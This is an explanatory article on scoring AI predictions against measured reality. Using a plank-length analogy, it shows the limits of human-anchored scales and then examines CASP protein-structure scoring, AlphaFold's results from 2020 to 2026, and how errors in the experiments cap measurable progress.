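# Measuring AI above human level where scores are checked against reality: protein structures, weather and forecasting questions

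## What does it mean to score a prediction against reality?

Testers grade artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways. One is to compare a system with people. It might beat 90% of the candidates in an exam, or experts might prefer its work to a colleague's six times out of ten. The other is to compare its answer with a fact. If a weather model forecasts 21 degrees for Tuesday noon and the thermometer reads 19, the error is two degrees, regardless of how other forecasters did. Predictions of protein structures, weather and world events are all scored the second way, and skilled people have competed in all three fields for decades. That makes these fields useful for measuring how far above human level a system is, which most tests of AI cannot do.

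Suppose people guess the lengths of planks by eye and miss by 10 cm on average, while program A misses by 5 cm and program B by 1 cm. Measuring the planks shows that B's average error is a fifth of A's, a difference that would hardly show if we only counted each program's wins against people.

### Scales that people set

A contest might consist of 20 planks, with the win going to the lower average error. Assuming, as all the figures in this example do, that everyone's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, A beats a typical person in more than 99 contests out of 100, and B wins practically all of them. Single-plank contests show the difference between A and B more clearly, because people win some of them by luck. A wins 70% of these and B wins 94%. But even single-plank contests barely separate programs much more accurate than B. A program with an average error of 0.1 cm would win 99.4%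 of them and one with 0.01 cm would win 99.94%, and a tester would need about a thousand contests to notice the difference.

Percentiles stop distinguishing between programs even sooner. If the best person in the sample averages 7 cm, A and B both outperform 100% of people, and so will every better program.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a well-known classification of progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. A system is "competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. The top level already includes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and Stockfish, which plays chess. A successor to AlphaFold with half the error would get the same rating.

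*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic "human-anchored" scale, on which human performance sets the levels. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. This scale reaches much further than percentiles do, but it still has an upper limit. About eight billion people are alive, so a task that only one of them could do sits just below level 10, and a task that nobody can do has no level.

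Chess shows how little room a score against humans can leave for measuring further progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts a chess program's expected win rate over the strongest human player of all time at 98.8%. On the Elo scale, which turns results into ratings, that is a gap of about 766 points. A second program, another 766 points stronger, would beat the first as reliably as the first beats the human, but its win rate against the human would rise only to 99.985%. Chess programmers avoid this problem by having programs play each other. This ranks the programs without relying on human opponents, but it still doesn't measure how far they are from perfect play.

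Human level is also hard to locate on such a scale. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) score an AI by the share of a human sample that it outperforms. They mention a stricter test, in which the AI must reach the highest score in the sample, but add that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best of 100 people guessing plank lengths may be off by 7 cm on average, but nobody knows how far off the best of 10,000 would be.

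There are still good reasons to compare AI with people. Percentiles put results with different units, such as centimetres of plank and marks in a history exam, on one scale. Human work also provides a comparison when there is no fact to check an answer against, as is the case for many tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) compares AI output with that of industry experts on real tasks from their jobs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) follows the same approach, in which a judge compares the two pieces without knowing which one the AI produced, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. This score counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Judges also disagree. In a check of 32 such comparisons, Google's Gemini model reached the same verdict as human experts in 23.

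Human graders become unreliable when the work is better than their own. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wrote in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people would be "poor proxies for ground truth" in judging superhuman models. In the plank example, suppose a grader whose own estimates miss by 10 cm chooses between A's and B's guesses by picking the one closer to her estimate. B's guess is closer to the true length for 87% of planks, but she picks it only 57% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

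Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions instead. They found that GPT-4, then a leading language model, forecast sports records that improved and later got worse, which is impossible. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as when a program adds 30 cm to the length of every plank it measures.

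### Scales that a measurement sets

A tape measure removes most of these difficulties. The recorded length of the plank is the *ground truth*, the outcome or measurement that a tester compares the prediction with. People err by 10 centimetres, A by 5 and B by 1. The scale works the same way on either side of human performance, so it can also score a program that errs by 0.1.

The people who set that mark are the *human reference*, the particular people, with their tools and methods, whose score a tester compares with the AI's. The choice of people can change the result. If a group of carpenters averaged 4 cm, B would have passed the human reference and A would not. Their guesses must also be collected before the lengths of the planks are public, because after that people may already know them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that forecasts events, points out that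 good human forecasts can't be collected later if they weren't collected when the questions were set.

A *baseline* is something much humbler, a simple rule that takes no expertise to apply. For the planks it could be to answer with the average length of all planks every time. Suppose that this rule misses by 20 cm. The *skill score* is then the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than the baseline's:

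skill = 100% × (1 − error ÷ baseline error)

People get 50%, A gets 75% and B gets 95%. Anyone who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. Dividing by the baseline's error adjusts for how hard the task was. If all the planks were nearly the same length, an error of 1 cm would be easy to achieve, and the skill score would be low because the baseline's error would be small too.

### When the ruler is wrong

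If the ruler itself is wrong by 2 cm on average, sometimes reading long and sometimes short, B's true error of 1 cm will appear to be about 2.2 cm. Independent errors of this kind combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is √(1² + 2²).

| | True error | Error by the faulty ruler | True skill | Skill by the faulty ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 cm | 10.2 cm | 50% | 49% |
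| Program A | 5 cm | 5.4 cm | 75% | 73% |
| Program B | 1 cm | 2.2 cm | 95% | 89% |
| A flawless program | 0 cm | 2.0 cm | 100% | 90% |

The ruler's error barely changes the scores of the people and program A. But it now accounts for most of B's measured error, so B scores nearly as well as a program that makes no errors. The *measurement limit* is the point where errors in the ground truth are as large as errors in the predictions, so the score can no longer rank them. Here it is 2 cm.

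If the ruler's errors were purely random, a very large number of planks would still distinguish 2.2 cm from 2.0 cm. But real instruments tend to have systematic errors, which more planks do not remove. If the ruler always reads 2 cm too long, a program that predicts the true lengths perfectly gets an error of 2 cm. A program that has learned to reproduce the ruler's error gets an error of zero, so it ranks first despite being less accurate.

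The *predictability limit* is the average error that even the best possible forecaster would make with the information available. Suppose the task is to guess today how long a plank will be after someone saws it tomorrow, and the cut varies by an average of 3 cm in ways that nobody can know in advance. The best forecaster will then miss by 3 cm on average, however accurately the plank is measured afterwards. A forecaster who could inspect the saw might reduce that error to 2 cm.

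Both limits differ from the perfect score, which is just the end of the scale: an error of 0 cm, or a skill of 100%. A flawless program gets 90% with the faulty ruler, and the best possible forecaster gets about 85% with the wandering saw and a good ruler. Real scales have the same gap. CASP, the main contest in protein-structure prediction, scores each predicted structure from 0 to 100 by a measure called GDT_TS. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, considered a score of 100 highly unlikely because the experiments themselves contain errors, and put the expected limit at about 90. The research organisation Epoch AI scores forecasts of world events on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. A forecaster would reach 100% only by being certain and right about every event.

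### Proteins, weather and world events

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to compute that shape from the chain's sequence. Every two years CASP releases the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet made public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, which are the ground truth. Of the 52 experimental structures in the 2020 round, 42 came from X-ray crystallography, seven from electron microscopy of frozen samples and three from nuclear magnetic resonance. The human reference is the *expert groups*, research teams that may intervene by hand. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) explains that these groups get about two weeks for most proteins and can first study all the predictions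 from the *servers*, programs that must answer automatically within 72 hours. AlphaFold2, the AI system that came first in 2020, also entered as an expert group, so the people it beat were the other expert groups.

Weather forecasts predict the state of the atmosphere hours or days ahead. For global forecasts of wind, pressure and temperature, the ground truth is usually an *analysis*, a best estimate of that state that combines observations with a weather model, and the score is an average error over the globe. The benchmark is a physics-based model that meteorologists have improved over decades, so the comparison involves people only as the model's makers. For hurricanes, human forecasters can be scored directly. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* explains that this US agency issues an official forecast every six hours, giving the position of the storm's centre and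 its strongest wind up to five days ahead. After the storm, the agency reviews all the available data and determines a "best track", which serves as the ground truth. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position for the same time. The agency therefore produces both the human forecast and the ground truth used to score it. Its baselines are two simple statistical models, one for the track and one for the wind.

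Forecasters of world events give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a certain party wins an election. The ground truth is what happens, coded 1 or 0, and the Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The strongest human reference is *superforecasters*, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, recruited 39 of them for nine days and gave each 20 questions drawn at random from 200. About halfway through, the participants could read one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss them. AI systems had to beat the score of the median forecast, with eight forecasts per question on average and never fewer than three. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that "superforecaster level" means the level of top experts or of their pooled judgement,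 not perfect prediction.

Even in this field, human forecasts sometimes stand in for the ground truth. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and some stay open for a long time. Until such a question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast against the market crowd's forecast from the day before, so an AI that rightly disagrees with the crowd loses points.

In all three fields, the AI competes with people who use tools. Hurricane forecasters use computer models as guidance. The superforecasters ran web searches and could see each other's forecasts. In protein prediction, the tools now include the AI itself. CASP's organisers say that AlphaFold2's structural models were a very useful starting point for predictors in the 2022 round, and for 2024 they arranged for similar models to become public as soon as the servers' predictions were in.

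Researchers have not settled which tools people should have when they are compared with AI. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human participants in a benchmark may use tools, including AI tools. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same tools. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that better technology makes people more capable, so human performance rises over time. If the plank-guessers can use program A as an aid, their average error may fall from 10 cm to 5 cm or less. A then no longer has a lead over people, although it still misses by 5 cm. Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence against large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010. Comparisons on proteins, weather and world events have no such cut-off, so each result holds against people with the tools of that year.

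## How does CASP score a predicted protein structure, and when did AI pass the expert groups?

CASP is a blind test, so entrants must submit their predicted structures, called *models*, before the laboratories publish the measured ones. Expert groups typically have three weeks, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, and servers have 72 hours. An entrant may submit up to five models of each protein and marks one as its first choice.

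CASP (2026) bars its independent assessors from competing in the parts of the experiment that they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. In 2020, CASP received more than 67,000 predictions from 97 research groups using 215 methods. The assessors split many of the proteins into domains, compact parts that can fold by themselves, and score these separately. A prediction that gets both halves of a protein right but the angle between them wrong can therefore still score well.

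### Turning distances into a score

A model is a list of coordinates, one set for each atom. GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score", uses only the alpha carbons. Each amino acid has one, and together they trace the protein's backbone. Because each model has its own coordinate system, a program first shifts and rotates the model to fit the experimental structure as closely as possible, a step called superposition. The program then measures the distance from each alpha carbon in the model to the same atom in the experimental structure, in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring alpha carbons along the chain are about 3.8 Å apart.

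The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1 is the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within 1 Å of their measured positions, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. The program looks for the best superposition at each cut-off separately. If a model of a protein with 200 amino acids places 140 alpha carbons within 1 Å, 180 within 2 Å, 192 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å, the percentages are 70, 90, 96 and 100, and their average, the GDT_TS, is 89.

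If a single superposition is best at all four cut-offs, the formula is equivalent to giving each atom a mark and averaging the marks. An atom within 1 Å of its correct position gets 100, one between 1 and 2 Å away gets 75, one between 2 and 4 Å gets 50, and one between 4 and 8 Å gets 25. Any atom farther away gets 0.

This is the main difference from an older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose a model places 95 of 100 atoms within half an ångström, but the last five form a loose tail that is 20 Å off. Its RMSD is a poor 4.5 Å, the same as that of a second model with every atom 4.5 Å out of place. GDT_TS gives the first model 95 and the second 25, which is much closer to how a biologist would rate them.

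Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that a score above 50 usually means the backbone has the right overall fold. A score of 80 corresponds to an RMSD of about 2.5 Å, and 90 to about 1.5 Å.

Because of the cut-offs, moving an atom from 0.9 Å to 0.1 Å from its measured position does not raise the score. CASP therefore also reports a stricter version, GDT_HA (for "high accuracy"), with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 40% of the atoms in the worked example were within 0.5 Å, that model would get a GDT_HA of 74. Neither score accounts for the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry.

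### Ranking the entrants

GDT_TS measures a prediction's distance from the experimental structure, so a group's score does not depend on who else took part, but its CASP ranking does because the rankings use *z-scores*. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's result on a protein lies above or below the average of all groups. The standard deviation measures how widely the groups' results spread.

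Suppose the groups average 60 on a protein, with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 89 gets a z-score of 2.9. Two years later the groups have better software, and on a similar protein they average 85 with a standard deviation of 4. A model that scores 89 is as close to the experimental structure as before, but its z-score is now 1.0.

According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, the organisers compute z-scores for all the models of a protein, then recompute them without the models that scored below −2. They raise any z-score still below a chosen floor to that floor, and add up each group's z-scores over all the proteins. One version of the ranking uses a floor of −2 and another uses 0. With a floor of 0, a bad prediction counts the same as an average one, which encourages groups to take risks. Assessors can also replace GDT_TS with their own formula, which combines several measures.

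A skipped protein counts as −2 in the first version, which can decide who wins. In CASP's 2024 ranking for protein complexes, structures made of several chains, the expert group kozakovvajda predicted 34 of 37 targets. It lost six points for the three it skipped and finished 11th with 9.42. Without that penalty it would have scored 15.42, just above the winner, KiharaLab, with 15.36. It came first in the version with a floor of 0.

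### AlphaFold2 passes the other expert groups

For most of CASP's history, an accurate model needed a template, a related protein whose structure somebody had already measured. Scores fell sharply where no template existed. In CASP13, the 2018 round, groups introduced effective deep learning methods, and the trend line through the best models' scores rose above 60 even for the hardest proteins. A score of 60 usually means that the fold is right but many atoms are several ångströms out of place. DeepMind's first AlphaFold led that round.

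In 2020, the trend line fell from about 95 for easy proteins to about 85 for the most difficult ones. Most of the improvement over earlier rounds came from AlphaFold2, a new system with a different design. Its developers' paper, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over 92 domains. Counting the best of its five models for each domain, AlphaFold2 scored above 70 on 87 domains and above 90 on 58. CASP's organisers had expected experimental error to stop further progress at roughly 90. Other groups got a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

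In the assessors' ranking, AlphaFold2 had a summed z-score of 244.0, and the next group had 90.8. Over 92 domains, AlphaFold2 averaged about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the runner-up about 1.0. These scores measure distance from the average result, so they don't show that AlphaFold2 was 2.7 times as accurate. The runner-up did well by the standards of a normal year, but AlphaFold2 was far ahead of every other group.

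AI passed the expert groups on single proteins in 2020, when AlphaFold2 beat teams of specialists who had the best other software available. Many of those teams also ran neural networks, and they could look at the servers' predicted structures before submitting their own.

The results for servers, which are programs that run unattended, give a second date for when AI reached the level of the best experts. This date does not depend on AlphaFold2, because DeepMind did not enter a server. In 2020, other laboratories' servers did about as well as the best groups of any kind had done in 2018. By then, the best entry was well beyond that level.

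DeepMind's team had itself entered as an expert group, which raises the question of how much its people contributed. Researchers took weekly turns running the system and checking each prediction in a standard notebook. Jumper and colleagues write that they submitted almost all the models without manual changes. They describe the exceptions in detail, and three of these required substantial work.

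The largest was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme 2,180 amino acids long, which CASP had also released in nine pieces as separate targets. AlphaFold2 works partly from an alignment, a table of related sequences from other organisms lined up position by position, and for several pieces it found too few related sequences. Searching with the whole sequence found more. But the program had trained on short stretches of protein, and parts of its model of the full chain came out collapsed or unfolded. The researchers therefore cut the long alignment into pieces, predicted a structure from each, and used some of the results as templates for predicting the whole chain.

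This raised the average GDT_TS of the nine pieces from 67.4 to 85.4, with one piece rising from 16.6 to 83.3. The team then retrained the program on longer stretches, and the new version averaged 86.5 without human help.

One transporter protein can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell, and nobody could tell which form the laboratory had captured. AlphaFold2's five models were nearly identical, so the researchers removed most of the sequence alignment and supplied templates of the other form until the program produced it. They then submitted some models of each form. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the first search found only 19 aligned sequences. The team added five more and tried an experimental version of the network that makes several different predictions.

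These efforts made a large difference for a few proteins but had little effect on the overall result. The gain on the nine polymerase pieces, the only large gain the team quantified, adds less than two points to AlphaFold2's average over 92 domains. People could also build that gain into the program before the CASP season ended.

### What people still added in 2024

By CASP16, the 2024 round, most of the experts were using AlphaFold themselves, so the contest now tested what people could add to AI. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein monomer predictions*, list the methods of 68 entrants, 58 of which used AlphaFold2, its successor AlphaFold3, or both.

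*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* describes how the Elofsson group entered AlphaFold3 twice, once as an automatic server with default settings and once with people overseeing the predictions and stepping in for large targets. The manual work brought no significant improvement. In CASP's *groups analysis*, the server averages a GDT_TS of 86.3 and the manual entry 85.7. This difference may mean nothing, because the manual entry covered 84 domains and the server 83, and a score of about 35 on the extra domain would account for all of it.

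Several other laboratories also entered both an expert group and a server. These are the average GDT_TS scores of their best entries of each kind, all over the same number of domains:

| Laboratory or team | Expert group | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Zheng | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| MULTICOM | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Kihara | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| DeepFold | 82.3 | 81.7 |

The Kihara laboratory was the only one whose expert entry led by more than a point. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory may run different software in its two entries, but it gives little evidence that three weeks of human attention improve a model of a single protein. Yang-Server, which had to answer automatically within three days, won the whole category.

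Yang-Server's average GDT_TS of 87.6 is close to the 88.0 that AlphaFold2's first-choice models averaged in 2020, on different proteins. But its z-scores are far lower than AlphaFold2's, averaging about 0.4 per domain, because nearly every group predicted well by 2024. Ranks exaggerate small differences for the same reason. The default AlphaFold3 server came 23rd in the main z-score ranking, although its average GDT_TS was only 1.3 points below the winner's.

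The groups that beat the default AlphaFold runs did so mostly by giving it better inputs and choosing more carefully among its predictions. At least 31 of the 68 entrants on Yuan and colleagues' list had worked on improving the alignments. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* also lists the choice of which fragment of the full sequence to model, and reports that AlphaFold3 was better than AlphaFold2 at estimating the quality of its own models. Leading groups also ran the programs many times to get more candidates. With enough sampling, AlphaFold2 did as well as AlphaFold3 on complexes by the standard measures.

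A script can run all of these steps, which is probably why the servers kept up. Choosing the best candidate remained difficult for everyone. The default AlphaFold3 server matched the best methods when only each group's first choice counted, but fell slightly behind when the best of its five models counted. So the leading groups had made better models than the default server, but often could not tell which of their five was the best.

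People contributed more to predictions of complexes. An entrant may first have to work out the stoichiometry, meaning how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Haemoglobin, for example, has two copies each of two different chains. *Improving AlphaFold2 and 3-based protein complex structure prediction with MULTICOM4 in CASP16* reports that the MULTICOM team's entries did best in the phase where CASP withheld this information. The team combined AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 with better alignments, several ways of ranking the models, and a separate prediction of the stoichiometry.

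Antibodies bound to their targets were the clearest case of an expert group beating AlphaFold. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the kozakovvajda group succeeded on more than 60% of these, well ahead of everyone else, without using AlphaFold as its main modelling tool. CAPRI is a sister experiment devoted to complexes. Its eighth evaluation, *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era*, also found that human predictors still outperformed AI on difficult targets, particularly those with antibodies or nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). That evaluation covered only 11 targets, and AlphaFold did well on them overall in a retrospective assessment.

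The kozakovvajda group's advantage came from a different computational method, which could itself run as a server one day, so these results don't show human judgement beating software. In the 2024 ranking for complexes, which KiharaLab won, two of the Yang laboratory's servers came second and third, ahead of almost all the expert groups. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room left for improving the backbones of single proteins. For complexes, they recommend using AlphaFold-based methods with either expert guidance or one of the better servers.

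### The 2026 round

CASP17 had 269 registered entrants, of which 195 were expert groups and 74 were servers (CASP, 2026). The organisers focused on the kinds of structure that current methods still predict poorly, and at first released the protein targets without stoichiometry. The conference on the results opened in Rome on 30 November 2026.

The Xinhua journalists Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places. The team came first for single proteins on both overall accuracy and the combined score. It also came first for complexes in general and for immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. Its system, EnsembleFold, uses a supercomputer to run several prediction engines in parallel and then selects among their models, an approach that worked in 2024.

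The team ranked first for complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, but only among servers, so an expert group may have done better. The other rankings also don't show how large the gap between people and servers was, because a group can come first by ten points of GDT_TS or by a tenth of a point. In 2024, when 23 places spanned 1.3 points, the margin was often closer to a tenth of a point.

### Can general-purpose AI do it?

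By late 2026, researchers were also asking whether coding agents, general-purpose language models that write and run their own programs, could predict structures without specialised programs like AlphaFold. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave CASP16 targets to 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use other neural networks, including AlphaFold.

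The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. A score above 50 usually means the fold is right, so 56.9 is remarkable for a system that was not built to predict protein structures. But it is still lower than the 65.5 averaged by the weakest of the CASP16 entrants that predicted at least 70 domains.

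The agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold3 on proteins with a close template, but their average score was less than half of AlphaFold3's when the search found no template. They depended on templates much as the expert groups did before 2018.

This was not a blind test, because laboratories had released many of the CASP16 structures by then. An AI model could have seen the answers in training, although the score of 24.1 without databases suggests that the agents had memorised few of them. Like the expert groups, the agents also had trouble choosing among their own predicted structures. When an agent made two attempts at a protein, the long-established modelling program Rosetta and a standard physics-based energy calculation picked the better one barely more often than chance.

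## What happens to the score when predictions are as accurate as the experiment?

The experimental structure of a protein is itself a model that researchers have fitted to their data. In X-ray crystallography, they pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein, compute a map of where the electrons are, and build a chain of atoms into the map. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they combine images of many frozen copies of a molecule into a similar map. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows which atoms lie close together in the dissolved protein, rather than producing a map. A program then searches for structures that satisfy those distances.

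All three methods can put atoms in the wrong place. Where a map is blurred, the researcher has to guess how the chain runs. A part of the protein that keeps moving has no single position to record. In a crystal, neighbouring molecules touch, and the contact can push a loop away from the position it has in a living cell. A prediction that matched the protein's natural shape exactly would lose points for these differences.

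Very small errors in the experiment don't affect the score, because GDT_TS gives full marks to any atom within 1 Å of its measured position. Larger local errors lower it. If contacts in the crystal push a loop of 20 amino acids 3 Å out of place in a protein of 200, each of the loop's 20 scored atoms gets half marks, and a perfect prediction of the natural shape scores 95 out of 100.

### Where the limit of 90 came from

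Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organised CASP14 (the 2020 round), read the expected limit of 90 off a graph of past results rather than calculating it from known experimental errors. The graph plots the best score for each protein against the protein's difficulty, meaning how little it resembles proteins of known structure. The trend lines of earlier rounds meet the vertical axis, where difficulty is lowest, at about 90 (an RMSD of about 1.5 Å). For these easiest proteins, predictors could copy most of the structure from a close relative. The organisers took the missing ten points as a sign of errors and artifacts in the experiments.

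This rough estimate probably includes some prediction error, because even a close relative differs a little from the target protein, and older programs were poor at correcting for the difference. In 2020, the best model of each target scored above 90 for about two thirds of the 96 targets, so 90 can't have been the upper limit for every protein. A sharp map of a rigid protein leaves much less room for error than a blurred map of a flexible one.

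Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the backbones of models with a GDT_TS above 90 "competitive with experiment", meaning that they differ from the experimental structures by no more than the organisers would expect from experimental error alone. GDT_TS measures only the distance between the model and the experimental structure, so it can't be used to tell which is closer to the real protein.

As with the faulty ruler, further progress becomes hard to see near this limit. If the experiment has an error of 1.0 Å and the prediction has an independent error of 1.1 Å, the measured RMSD is about 1.5 Å. Halving the prediction's error lowers the measured RMSD to 1.14 Å, but halving it twice more lowers it only to 1.01 Å.

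### How much of the gap came from the experiments?

Before 2020, assessors could usually assume that a difference between model and experiment was an error in the model. AlphaFold2's results were too accurate for that assumption, so the organisers looked for other causes.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared the scores with the quality of the experimental data. The resolution of a map is the size of the finest detail it shows, so a smaller number means a sharper map. They sorted the X-ray structures into three ranges of resolution and averaged the best GDT_TS in each. The average fell as the resolution got worse, and it was lower still for the cryo-EM structures, which had resolutions between 2.2 and 3.8 Å. We would expect this if errors in the experiments were lowering the scores.

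But proteins with poor data also tend to be hard to predict. Well-studied protein families usually give good crystals and provide plenty of related structures for a program to learn from. In the easiest category, 90% of the targets had higher-resolution X-ray data, while in the hardest the large majority had low-resolution X-ray, cryo-EM or NMR data. The trend line for the score fell by about ten points from the easy end to the hard end, either because AlphaFold2 did worse without related structures or because the experimental structures were less accurate. The organisers conclude that they can't separate the two explanations with so few proteins. Even so, AlphaFold2 scored 93 on a bacterial enzyme with two difficult domains and a blurred map, at a resolution of 3.2 Å.

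Crystal contacts were another possible cause. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, examined seven targets with scores from 72 to 93. In each, the best models disagreed with the experiment only in small regions, and programs for refining models could not remove the differences. Of the 105 amino acids in these regions, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. CASP had not told the entrants how the molecules were packed. The organisers think the predictions for these regions are probably closer to the protein's natural shape than the crystal structure is. Many amino acids on a protein's surface lie near a crystal contact, so the evidence would be stronger with a comparison figure. The other 41 amino acids also need a different explanation.

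One of the lowest scores came from missing information, not a bad measurement. The target was a single chain from a flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with. The measured structure contains 52 chains, and each swaps part of its fold with a neighbour. Entrants did not know how the chains fit together, so they all predicted the shape of a chain on its own, which differs from its shape in the flagellum.

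The clearest evidence of a faulty ground truth came from NMR. *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14* covers three proteins with NMR structures. The best prediction for T1055 had a GDT_TS score of 90, but the best for T1029 scored only 47, which by itself would have counted as one of AI's worst failures of the round. Yet Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best predicted structures of T1029 agreed better with the NMR distance data than the experimental structure did. The third protein, T1027, moves so much that a low-scoring prediction may correctly show one of the shapes it takes.

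### Checking predictions against rawer data

The T1029 finding depended on comparing structures with the NMR measurements used to build the experimental structure. For every candidate, including the experimental structure itself, researchers can compute the distances between atoms and check how well they match the NMR data. GDT_TS can't test the experimental structure because it uses that structure as the standard of comparison, so the structure would score 100 by definition.

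Researchers built the experimental structure to fit the data, so if a prediction made without the data fits better, that is strong evidence for the prediction. Something similar happened with T1088, a membrane protein of 238 amino acids. CASP gave entrants the protein's NMR data in advance, but some groups ignored the data and predicted the structure from the sequence alone. Their models fitted the data better than the models other groups had built using the data.

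The same approach can also reveal errors in the predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 crystallographic maps in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). They computed the maps without using the published structures, so that errors in those structures could not carry over. Many predictions matched very closely, but their average correlation with the maps was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even some predictions that AlphaFold marked as very high confidence were wrong. Some had whole domains at the wrong angle, and others had stretches of backbone or side chains in places where the map showed no atoms.

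This comparison favoured the published structures, because researchers had fitted them to the same crystals. A fairer comparison is with a second experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at proteins that had formed two different kinds of crystal, in which the molecules have different neighbours. The two high-resolution structures of such a protein typically differed by 0.6 Å, while AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the crystal structure by 1.0 Å. So for proteins with good X-ray data, predictions were less accurate than a second experiment would have been, even after allowing for crystal packing.

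This suggests that the organisers' limit of 1.5 Å was too lenient for well-measured proteins. GDT_TS doesn't penalise errors below 1 Å and often doesn't reflect wrong angles between domains, so it can also stop improving while predictions still have errors that would be visible in a good map. The stricter GDT_HA can detect some of these errors.

Less processed experimental data also help when a confident prediction and an experimental structure disagree. In 2020, some of AlphaFold2's less accurate estimates of its own error were for proteins with doubtful experimental structures, including the NMR targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch could flag bad experiments. But the results from the crystallographic maps show that the confident prediction may be the one that is wrong, so a mismatch alone is not enough to show that the experiment is bad.

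Laboratories already use predictions to improve their structures. In CASP14, experimenters used entrants' models to solve three difficult crystal structures and a fourth structure from a low-resolution cryo-EM map. A model also helped them correct another structure, in which they had assigned the wrong part of the sequence to a stretch of the map. In 2024, an assessor compared how well the predicted and experimental structures fitted the cryo-EM maps and suggested possible corrections to three of the experimental ones.

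These corrections make the ground truth more accurate but less independent of the predictions. A laboratory that starts from an AlphaFold model may keep some of the model's errors where the data are too blurred to reveal them, and AlphaFold's score would then count those errors as correct predictions.

### The plateau in 2024

The best scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though AlphaFold3 came out in that second period. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because predictions for most proteins probably already agree with experiments as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Between 2020 and 2024, low scores became rarer while high scores barely changed, as one would expect near a measurement limit.

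*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports more signs of this. For every domain, even the hardest, the best model had the right fold. Predictions again agreed better with high-resolution structures. Two of the targets with low agreement also had poor scores on MolProbity, a program that checks whether a structure is chemically plausible, so the experimenters may have had trouble resolving those two structures.

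Experimental error doesn't explain all of the low scores. In 2024, the best score was below 90 for 21 of the 54 domains and whole proteins that CASP assessed, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. Size lowers GDT_TS directly, because if a prediction bends a long protein slightly in the middle, the atoms at the far end move by several ångströms, even though each half is correct. Laboratories also tend to measure large proteins by cryo-EM, so the lower scores for cryo-EM structures may reflect the size and complexity of the proteins more than the quality of the maps.

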